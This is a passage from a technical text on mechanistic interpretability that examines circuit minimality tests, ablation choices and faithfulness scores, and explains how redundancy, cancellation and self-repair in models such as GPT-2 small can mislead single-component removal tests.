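Neither a percentage nor $\tau$ takes account of how much the score changes when someone removes an edge that the task does not need. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure that change and use it to set the threshold. They define the effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ as

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|,$$

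where $s$ is the task score on a single prompt $x$ with right answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. The absolute value is inside the average. If removing an edge raises the score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, $\delta$ is 1, although the average score has not changed. This is stricter about what counts as idle than comparing $F(C)$ with $F(C \setminus \{v\})$, where such effects cancel out.

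Shi and colleagues create unnecessary edges for comparison, because finding the circuit's own unnecessary edges is the purpose of the test. They add to the circuit a random path from the input to the output that contains at least one new edge, and call the result an inflated circuit, $C^I$. They then pick one of the new edges at random, $e^I$, and measure $\delta(e^I, C^I)$. Repeating this many times shows how large an effect to expect from an edge that does not belong.

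For an edge $e^*$ of the candidate circuit $C^*$, the null hypothesis is that the edge matters:

$$H_0:\; P\big(\delta(e^*, C^*) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > q^*.$$

Shi and colleagues set $q^* = 0.9$, so an edge matters if its effect exceeds that of more than 90% of random edges. To test this, they sample $n$ random edges and count the number $k$ that $e^*$ beats. The $p$-value is the probability of a count of $k$ or lower if the true rate were exactly 90%:

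$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} (q^*)^i (1 - q^*)^{n-i}.$$

If $p$ is small enough, they reject the null hypothesis and call the edge unnecessary. The significance level is $\alpha = 0.05$ for the circuit as a whole. Testing each edge at that level would produce too many false alarms, so they apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of edges tested, $m$. A circuit fails the minimality test if any edge has a $p$-value below $\alpha/m$.

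They sampled 10,000 random edges for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each of the others. With 10,000 samples, an edge at exactly 90% would beat 9,000 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 30. For a circuit of 1,041 edges, the corrected level is about 0.00005, and an edge counts as unnecessary if it beats fewer than roughly 8,880. Without the correction, the cut-off would be about 8,950. With this many samples, the correction makes little difference, and the outcome depends largely on the choice of $q^*$.

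The test treats each edge as necessary unless there is convincing evidence that it is not. A circuit passes when the test finds no such evidence for any of its edges, which is weaker than evidence that every edge matters. With few samples, a circuit could pass because the test was not sensitive enough to detect an unnecessary edge.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the test to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The others included the induction circuit, which repeats a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

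| Task | Model | Minimality test |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's | Compiled transformer | Passes |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled transformer | Passes |
| Induction | Two-layer attention-only transformer | Passes |
| Docstring | Four-layer attention-only transformer | Passes, according to the main text |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fails |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fails |

(The caption of the paper's own results table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis. For minimality that would reverse every result, and the text makes clear that a tick means a pass.)

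*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* is also inconsistent about the docstring circuit. An appendix lists it among the failures and reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones. The main text counts it as minimal but adds that a few of its edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness. The main text's explanation is that random edges in this small model have almost no effect, so an edge can have a larger effect than they do and still contribute very little. Passing a threshold of this kind can show that an effect is larger than background, but not that it is large enough to matter.

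Shi and colleagues removed edges cumulatively from the two circuits that failed, starting with the edges that had the smallest individual effects. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit, which Conmy and colleagues had already simplified, and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit with no loss of faithfulness. In the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness did not decline steadily as Shi and colleagues removed edges, which they attribute to complications such as the negative heads.

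These percentages are stronger evidence than the individual tests because the circuit still worked with all the edges absent at once, including any that could back each other up. A different order of removal might have allowed more edges to be removed, so the percentages are not upper limits.

The method assumes that a random path is irrelevant to the task. If many random paths carried useful information, their edges would have large effects and make the threshold too high, so necessary edges would look unnecessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents the test as a principled way to choose ACDC's threshold, but the test replaces one arbitrary number with a reference distribution and another number, $q^*$. The new threshold is better in that it adapts to the model and the task.

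The test does not solve the problem of backups, because it still removes one edge at a time. In the toy model with both $C_1$ and $C_2$ in the circuit, $\delta$ is 0 for every edge, so the test would classify the entire circuit as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues consider it an advantage that their tests, unlike Wang and colleagues' criterion, do not require a search through the space of circuits. But the context sets in that criterion are what reveal a backup.

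Random controls can also calibrate tests of whole circuits. Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components outside it, with the same number of heads and MLPs. This separates the effect of losing the circuit from the effect of losing capacity in general. The comparison can be unfair if researchers chose the circuit for its large effect, because they did not choose the random set that way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are exchangeable. It notes that rejecting this hypothesis does not establish minimality.

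### How much the ablation value and score matter

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's edges with those of published circuits across a range of $\tau$ values. They summarised the agreement as the area under a curve, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted inputs | Task's own score, corrupted inputs | KL divergence, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
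| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

For the indirect-object task, changing either the score or the ablation value reduced ACDC's agreement with the published circuit from good to little better than guessing. The docstring results hardly changed. The published circuits may account for part of the disagreement. People found them using their own choices of score and ablation, and Conmy and colleagues warn that they may include extra edges and omit important ones. Miller and colleagues used compiled transformers to show how a mismatch in such choices can make a sound algorithm look bad.

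The logit difference was hard to use because a partial circuit can score higher than the model. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of ACDC that aimed for a high logit difference, and the score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during one run. A rule that rewards closeness to the model's score would discard helpful components while the circuit scores above the model, even though it would keep them if the circuit scored below. A rule that deletes an edge whenever the score changes little in either direction did even worse on the indirect-object task than maximising the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the KL divergence was the least flawed option they had tried.

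Some findings hold under different ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the examples in a prompt lead a model to add one to every sum. Knocking out a group of heads made the model give the ordinary sum every time, so its accuracy on the off-by-one answers fell to 0%. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, with averages over ordinary sums, or with values chosen separately for each prompt. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

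Other results change sharply with the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* obtained its circuits using values from corrupted prompts, then tested them with mean ablation. Docstring circuits from Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one from Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The pattern across its experiments is consistent with results becoming more sensitive to the method as more edges are ablated. If so, the smallest circuits are the most affected, because testing them means ablating nearly everything else. Results seem more likely to hold across methods when a researcher removes a few heads with a large effect from an otherwise intact model.

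The test result also depends on exactly what the researcher ablates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a circuit made of edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The source-level method inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also undermine a single-removal test, because if a component has two selected edges, removing either one still leaves all of the component's outgoing edges in the circuit.

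### When the score prefers the worse circuit

All of these tests assume that a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They calculated each circuit's KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, then measured how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on 100 different prompts or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid year. They used resample ablation for both measurements. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on the second measure.

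Four automated search methods, including ACDC, produced circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. With resample ablation in both measurements, the KL divergence misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method (20.6% for ACDC). Changing the score reduced the error rate only slightly, from 18.0% across all four methods with the KL divergence to 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities. Changing the ablation value had a larger effect, raising the rate for the KL divergence to 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation.

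Many of these errors were small. With resample ablation, the circuit with the better score was worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacement prompts, so a gap of 1 point is about three answers in 300. Some reversals are also unsurprising because one measure compares whole distributions and the other compares only the top answer. These circuits were also judged worse using resample ablation, which is itself one of the disputed choices.

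Larger errors occurred in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues made the candidates by swapping components of a known circuit for others. On the greater-than task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of candidate pairs, and the circuit it preferred was worse by an average of 25.5 points. Resample ablation misranked 4.4% of pairs.

Their explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because the replacement values disrupt it little, even if it doesn't reproduce what the model does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible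 groups of connections was enough. This shows that the ranking can depend on signals outside the circuits, but they had selected the cases and tried up to 50 sets for each, so it doesn't show that most misrankings have this cause.

Misranking also occurred between circuits that differed by a single swapped component. A single-removal test makes a similar comparison, between a circuit with and without one component. An edge may therefore pass the test because it helps the remaining components work despite the replacement values, even if it does little for the task in the intact model.

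## Three ways the single-component test gives the wrong answer

The single-removal test can misjudge a component even with a suitable score, a sound ablation value and unlimited prompts, because it removes each one while all the others are still working. An invented example with a known formula for the score shows how, since we can check the test's results against the formula.

### An example with eight heads

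Suppose that each of eight attention heads, $h_1$ to $h_8$, is either on (1) or off (0), and that the score is

$$F = 2\max(h_1,h_2) + h_3 + 0.04(h_4+h_5+h_6) + 0.5h_7 - 0.5h_8.$$

With every head on, the model's score is 3.12. The test starts from the whole model and ablates (turns off) one head at a time, restoring each before ablating the next. A head counts as necessary if ablating it changes the score by more than 0.05 in either direction.

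| Head removed | Score | Change | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ or $h_2$ | 3.12 | 0 | Unnecessary |
| $h_3$ | 2.12 | −1.00 | Necessary |
| $h_4$, $h_5$ or $h_6$ | 3.08 | −0.04 | Unnecessary |
| $h_7$ | 2.62 | −0.50 | Necessary |
| $h_8$ | 3.62 | +0.50 | Necessary |

The test keeps $h_3$, $h_7$ and $h_8$. These three heads alone score 1.00, or 32% of the full score. The pair $\{h_1, h_3\}$ scores 3.00, or 96%, with one fewer head.

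Most of the shortfall comes from **redundancy**. Either $h_1$ or $h_2$ can supply the same 2 points, so removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score to 1.12. The two heads are a jointly necessary set. Making each deletion permanent partly solves this, because once $h_1$ is gone, removing $h_2$ lowers the score by 2 points. Going through the heads in order then gives $\{h_2, h_3, h_7, h_8\}$, which scores 3.00. This circuit is faithful but omits $h_1$, which the model has as a backup. Going in reverse order would keep $h_1$ instead of $h_2$.

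The circuit also keeps $h_7$ and $h_8$, because of **cancellation**. Head $h_7$ adds 0.5 to the score and $h_8$ subtracts 0.5, so removing either one changes the score by 0.5, but removing both leaves it at 3.12. Permanent deletion doesn't help, because removing either head first still changes the score by 0.5. A signed test, which counts only drops, would delete $h_8$ and keep $h_7$, leaving the circuit $\{h_2, h_3, h_7\}$ with a score of 3.50, or 112% of the model's score. Keeping both heads is a mistake only if the claim is that the behaviour needs each of them. Someone describing everything the model computes would want to include both.

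The heads $h_4$ to $h_6$ illustrate **accumulation**. Each contributes less than the threshold, and removing all three lowers the score by only 0.12. With thirty such heads instead of three, the full score would be 4.20, and the test would discard heads that together contribute 1.20, or 29% of it. Deleting heads permanently as the test proceeds doesn't help, because each removal still lowers the score by only 0.04 relative to the circuit just before it. A limit on the total loss would stop the deletions in time, but which of these heads survived would depend only on the order in which they were tested.

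### Changing the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 0.03 fixes accumulation, since $h_4$, $h_5$ and $h_6$ now pass. However, the resulting circuit, $\{h_3, \dots, h_8\}$, scores only 1.12, or 36%. The heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ are still missing because each has an effect of exactly 0, which fails at any threshold above 0. Lowering the threshold also doesn't fix cancellation, because it can only add heads. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove $h_7$ and $h_8$, but only because their effects happen to be smaller than that of $h_3$.

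Small effects also take many prompts to detect. If the same contribution is spread over twice as many heads, each head's effect is half as large and takes four times as many prompts to detect.

Redundant components in a trained network are unlikely to compensate for each other as exactly as the inputs to a maximum do. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, describes a less exact case in which two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. For example, suppose the third neuron's activation is a logistic function of its input, which starts at −4 and rises by 8 for each of the two neurons that is on. The activation is almost exactly 1 with both neurons on, 0.98 with one and 0.02 with neither. Removing one neuron when both are on therefore changes the activation by about 0.02, so the test misses both neurons at a threshold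 of 0.05 but detects both at 0.01. Whether a lower threshold helps with redundancy depends on how fully one component compensates for the loss of the other.

### Measuring the interaction

Redundancy and accumulation can look the same to someone who has only seen that several components matter little separately and a lot together. Comparing the joint effect with the separate effects tells them apart. The pairwise interaction of components $i$ and $j$ is

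$$I(i,j) = F(\text{all}) - F(\text{without } i) - F(\text{without } j) + F(\text{without both}).$$

This is the change in the score when both components go, minus the two changes when each goes alone, with a fall counted as negative. For the redundant pair,

$$I(h_1,h_2) = 3.12 - 3.12 - 3.12 + 1.12 = -2.$$

For two of the small heads it is $3.12 - 3.08 - 3.08 + 3.04 = 0$, because their effects simply add up. It is also 0 for the cancelling pair:

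$$I(h_7,h_8) = 3.12 - 2.62 - 3.62 + 3.12 = 0.$$

The separate changes of −0.5 and +0.5 sum to zero, so we would expect removing both components to change nothing. The single-removal test can't show this because it uses only the absolute value of each change.

Some scores discard the sign of a component's effect before the test begins. The KL divergence measures how far the output has moved from the model's, but not in which direction. Accuracy similarly loses the sign in the exclusive-or circuit of Hadad and colleagues, where removing either of two cancelling nodes makes half of the answers wrong and removing both makes them all correct again. The interaction between the two nodes is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 1 = +1$.

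A positive interaction can also mean that two components work in series. If the behaviour needs both, removing one does all the damage and removing the other adds nothing, so the interaction is again $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate token, induction or previous token head that supplies it. Each head in a pair had less effect once the other was removed. The single-removal test gives the right answer for components in series, since each one matters when removed alone. The sign of an interaction therefore narrows down how two components are related but does not fully determine it.

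Pairs are not always enough. For a larger set $T$, the interaction is whatever part of the joint change the smaller sets inside it leave unexplained:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, F(M \setminus R).$$

The change from removing a group then equals the sum of the single changes plus the interactions of every subset with two or more members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this identity with the signs of the interactions reversed, so in their paper redundancy between two components is positive. In the eight-head example, removing everything changes the score by −3.12. The single changes add up to −1.12, the interaction of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is −2, and the remaining 246 interactions are all 0. The number of interactions roughly doubles with each added head, so computing them all is impractical for a circuit of realistic size.

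The eleven later MLPs in GPT-2 small are an example of this comparison. Each seemed dispensable on its own, but removing all of them lowered the model's score by about 4.7 logits. If their individual effects had simply added up, removing one MLP would have lowered the score by about 0.42 logits on average, or 12%, which is hard to describe as not mattering much. Some of the loss was therefore probably due to interactions between the MLPs.

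The formula also applies to groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with their values on corrupted indirect-object prompts. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction was about +2.5 in the sign convention used here. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. Unlike the effects of $h_7$ and $h_8$, the effect of these heads depended on which other heads were active, so a single removal could not measure their contribution.

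Components can interact only if the computation between them and the score is nonlinear. In the eight-head formula, the maximum is the only nonlinear part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a component and the routes that bypass it is 0 if the later computation is linear plus a constant over the range of values involved. More generally, the size of the interaction is limited by how far the change of input moves the component and its bypass, and by how sharply the later computation curves.

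Compiled transformers mostly lack such interactions, because each operation in the program reads only the variables assigned to it. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A search algorithm can therefore recover the circuits of many compiled models perfectly without having to handle redundancy.

### Scores that change in steps

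A score can make components jointly necessary even when their contributions are additive. Suppose that three heads each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes −0.5. The model answers correctly whenever the difference is positive.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Probability of the right name (of the two) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Any one | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
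| Any two | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| All three | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |

Removing any one of the three heads changes the logit difference, so the single-removal test finds all three when it uses that metric. Accuracy changes only when all three are removed, so under accuracy the heads form a jointly necessary set that the test misses. Testing pairs would also miss them, because the accuracy interaction of each pair is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$. Only the three-way interaction, which is −1, shows the dependence.

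Averaging accuracy over many prompts makes it fall more gradually, because some prompts start with a logit difference close to zero. If the logit differences were spread evenly between 0 and 5, removing a head that contributes 1 would make a fifth of the answers wrong. On an easy task, where nearly every prompt has a large logit difference, accuracy might barely change.

A yes-or-no faithfulness test reintroduces a step at its threshold, whatever score it uses. In the version of the example with thirty small heads, suppose a circuit counts as faithful if its score drops by at most 1 point. Removing any 25 of the small heads lowers the score by exactly 1.00 and passes, but removing any 26 lowers it by 1.04 and fails. Each of the 27,405 possible sets of 26 heads is therefore jointly necessary. These sets don't correspond to any mechanism in the model, since the heads don't interact, and a different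 tolerance would produce different sets. By contrast, $h_1$ and $h_2$ stay jointly necessary under a finer score because they are redundant in the model itself.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers met the same difficulty in trying to define a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the best-known counterfactual theory, which David Lewis published in 1973. It says that when two events both occurred, the second causally depends on the first if the second would not have happened without the first. The single-removal test applies the same idea to a network, where ablating a component corresponds to the first event not happening. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have taken this theory for granted without allowing for its known problems, which bias their findings in predictable ways.

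One problem is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. In a standard example that Mueller repeats, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering depends on neither throw. Likewise, the heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each enough to produce their shared effect, so it depends on neither head.

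Preemption is similar, except that one cause keeps the other from acting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first shoot. If either assassin had been absent, the other would still have killed the dictator. In a network, the second assassin is like a backup head that becomes active only when another head stops working.

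Scores from knockouts alone can't distinguish the two cases. When heads are only on or off,

$$\max(h_1,h_2) = h_1 + h_2(1-h_1).$$

The left side describes two heads that both do the job, and the right side describes a main head with a backup that contributes only when the main head is off. The two sides give the same score for each of the four combinations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare what $h_2$ contributes before and after removing $h_1$.

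Mueller says that in preemption, ablation would reveal the main component but not the backup. That is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, or if the researcher measures what the main component contributes directly. If the backup fully replaces the main component and the researcher measures only the final score, the test misses both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about causes in general, noting that removing any one candidate leaves the outcome unchanged.

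Lewis dealt with preemption by tracing a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depends on the first assassin, but no such chain leads back to the second. He set symmetrical overdetermination aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about it. Joseph Halpern's later approach holds part of the context fixed while asking what would have happened without the cause. If the backup head is held at the low output it had in the intact model, removing the main head breaks the behaviour. If both heads are already active, removing one while holding the other at its usual output doesn't break the behaviour, so the researcher has to switch the other off too. Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality does this with the context set K.

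### Causes that leave the output unchanged

Mueller also argues that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect a later one that matters to the output, yet have almost no effect on the output. A test that measures only the final score would then leave the earlier component out of the circuit.

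Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. In an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists, an attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence had no inputs, so the circuit did not explain where the feature came from. Mueller reran the search using this feature's activation as the score instead of the difference between two possible next words. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers led to features for sequences of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences.

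The new circuit also contained features for numbered citations, which were common in the data and may explain little about how the model counts. Keeping every such local dependency would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some of them if the aim is to predict how a model will generalise, and accepts that considering only effects on the output may be enough for someone who just wants to edit or prune the model.

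### Proposed remedies and replies

Mueller does not recommend giving up counterfactual tests, since they are easy to run on a network, where researchers can set any activation. Testing every combination of components would reliably find missed causes, but this is impossible for networks of realistic size, so Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. Greedy search works badly when components are exactly redundant. In the eight-head example, a search that always removed the head whose removal lowered performance the most would remove $h_3$, $h_7$ and the three small heads before $h_1$ or $h_2$. Preemption may be easier to uncover, because a researcher can knock out the components already found and see which others start to matter.

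Another suggestion, which requires less computation, is to activate components as well as remove them. Mueller takes this idea from Heimersheim and Nanda and extends it. Starting with all eight heads off, turning on $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone raises the score from 0 to 2, so both now look important. The small heads still fall below the threshold, and $h_7$ and $h_8$ still look important. Mueller also recommends more varied data. A neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both help to predict the name of a country, and they could look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts but not on a broader one.

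*Skill Path* (2024) addresses preemption by intervening on all paths at once, so that no cause is judged while the others can compensate for its removal. But a joint intervention doesn't by itself show how the effect divides among the paths. For example, turning off all eight heads lowers the score to 0, whichever of them matter. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, object that testing combinations would make the search intractable, and propose combining removal with restoration instead. Mueller had also called for both kinds of intervention, so their proposal is closer to Mueller's position than their objection suggests.

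Even if a quick test can be allowed to miss a few components, Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the test will keep missing the same kinds. One could also object that the puzzles about causation concern events that either happen or don't, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but points out that researchers then apply a threshold, which turns the degrees back into a yes or no. In the eight-head example, measuring effects by degree is enough to detect accumulation, but it cannot detect two heads that replace each other exactly.

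*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that a preference for small circuits cannot resolve overdetermination. It helps when too many elaborate explanations fit the data, but $\{h_1,h_3\}$ and $\{h_2,h_3\}$ are equally small and equally faithful. The paper proposes requiring more of an explanation, such as correct predictions for a wider range of interventions. When a researcher knocks out $h_1$, the model keeps working, as $\{h_2,h_3\}$ predicts and $\{h_1,h_3\}$ does not. If the researcher knocks out $h_2$ instead, only $\{h_1,h_3\}$ predicts correctly, so a circuit needs both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to pass both tests. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks but sees no obstacle in principle, because researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like, changing one thing each time. The number of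 runs required remains a difficulty.

Only experiments can show how often the test fails in this way. Mueller cites evidence that redundancy is common in trained networks, including that developers can prune them without losing much performance. But in 2024, Mueller knew of no case in a large language model where several components were active at once and each was enough by itself. The known examples were all backups that took over after an ablation. Mueller expected that the effects of components that do the same thing would usually add up, so removing any one of them would make a measurable difference.

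## Jointly necessary heads found in real models

The best-known backup components are in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues identified three name movers, then knocked out all three at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, about 0.18. They had not yet found the backups, so the drop was presumably measured in the whole model rather than the finished circuit.

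To find the heads that had taken over, they then measured each remaining head's direct effect, which is the effect of what the head itself adds to the logits while the other heads' outputs stay fixed. The model had recovered partly because several heads that had helped slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. It had also recovered because the two negative name movers pushed less hard against the right name, and one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting both from zero), had begun to push in its favour.

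From the heads that helped after the knockout, Wang and colleagues picked eight that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary and report that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to the circuit. In the intact model, four of the eight attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do, and two attend to both names equally and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and head 9.7 attends to the second mention of the repeated name.

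There is weaker evidence that the eleven later MLPs of the same model are a second case. Removing them together took the logit difference to −1.1, and removing the first MLP alone had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues did not test smaller groups of the eleven, so a few of them might account for most of the drop. Removing nearly all of a model's MLPs may also ruin its handling of text in general, and the researchers did not rule this out by comparison with another task.

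### The minimality scores

An appendix to the paper lists each head in the circuit with the context set that Wang and colleagues used to show that the head matters. The table below gives about half of the entries. "Before" is the circuit's score with only the context set knocked out, and "after" is its score with the head knocked out as well.

| Head | Class | Context set | Before | After | Change |
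|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | Other three in class | 1.01 | 0.24 | −0.77 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Other three in class | 0.92 | 0.24 | −0.68 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Other three in class | 0.86 | 0.24 | −0.62 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | Other three in class | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
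| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Other two in class | 1.90 | 0.60 | −1.30 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate token | Other two in class | 1.66 | 0.60 | −1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Other two in class | 1.05 | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.31 | −0.97 |
| 2.2 | Previous token | 4.11 | 1.75 | 1.31 | −0.44 |
| 11.2 | Backup | Name movers and four backups | 1.37 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| 9.0 or 11.9 | Backup | "All name movers and negative heads" | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

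Removing the three name movers lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11. Then removing six of the backups, one at a time, lowers it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and finally 0.81. The backups account for more of the total drop than the name movers, so a study that stopped after the first three heads would miss most of the drop.

The last two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, have the smallest effects in the table. The claim that every head has an effect of at least 1% is based on a change of 0.04, which is 1.1% of the model's score of 3.56. The table rounds to two decimal places, so the true change could be from 0.03 to 0.05, or 0.8% to 1.4%. The 1% figure also seems to describe the smallest effect that Wang and colleagues found, not a standard they set in advance. Head 9.0 is one of the four backups that most resemble a name mover, yet 11.2, which favours the wrong name, has an effect ten times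 as large. The researchers measured these heads in different contexts, so the comparison is rough, but what a head attends to in the intact model seems a poor guide to its value as a backup.

Head 9.6 has one of the three largest positive direct effects in the intact model, yet removing it raises the score. It passes only because the criterion ignores the sign of the change. One possible reason for the rise is that removing the head increases the backup heads' contributions by more than the head itself contributed.

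A further problem is the first entry, which puts the intact circuit at 2.62. The main text implies 3.10. A score of 2.62 would make the circuit 74% faithful instead of 87%, and the appendix gives no reason for the difference. It matters for anyone who wants to calculate interactions. With 2.62 as the starting score, the two previous token heads have an interaction of

$$2.62 - 2.28 - 1.75 + 1.31 = -0.10,$$

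a slight sign of redundancy. With 3.10 it is +0.38, which would suggest that the heads work in series. The table's own value is the safer one to use, because a single set of runs probably produced all the entries.

The same figures show whether the heads in a class substitute for each other. If their contributions added up, the effects of removing each head last would sum to the loss from removing the whole class. For the S-inhibition heads the two totals nearly agree, at 2.26 and 2.38. For the duplicate token heads the individual effects sum to 2.81, but removing all three lowers the score by only 2.02, so these heads partly substitute for one another. This holds with either starting score, because the loss from 3.10 would be 2.50, which is still less than 2.81.

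The table doesn't show how many of the 26 heads a single-removal test would have missed. The effect of removing a head from the intact circuit can be calculated from its entries for only five heads: 9.9, the two previous token heads and the two negative name movers. If the intact circuit's score is 2.62, removing any one of the five changes it by at least 0.34, so the test would have found them all. If the score is 3.10, removing negative head 11.10 would change it by only 0.03 and the head would fail a 1% threshold, even though removing both negative heads raises the score by nearly one logit. The large effects elsewhere in the table, such as 0.77 for head 8.10, show that a head matters when the other heads in its class are removed, but not whether it matters when they are present.

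### Self-repair in other models

The backups perform self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. The amount of self-repair is the ablated component's direct effect minus the actual drop in the score. If a head directly adds 1 logit but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, the model has repaired 0.7.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. When they ablated an attention layer, other layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLPs suppress the model's most likely next token. Both effects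 appeared in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. They ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, replacing each head's output with its output on other text. They found that self-repair was widespread but incomplete and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, and they identified two mechanisms behind it.

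The first is the normalisation step just before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output can shrink the stream and therefore the divisor, which makes the remaining contributions larger. If the divisor falls by 5%, each remaining contribution grows by about 5%, even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda found that this could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

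Rushing and Nanda call the second mechanism anti-erasure. For example, suppose an early component $P$ adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component $N$, which depends on $P$, subtracts $0.7x$, so together they contribute $0.3x$. Ablating $P$ removes its $x$ but also stops $N$ from subtracting $0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that behave like $N$. The negative name movers fit the same description, since they reduced the logit less after the name movers were ablated.

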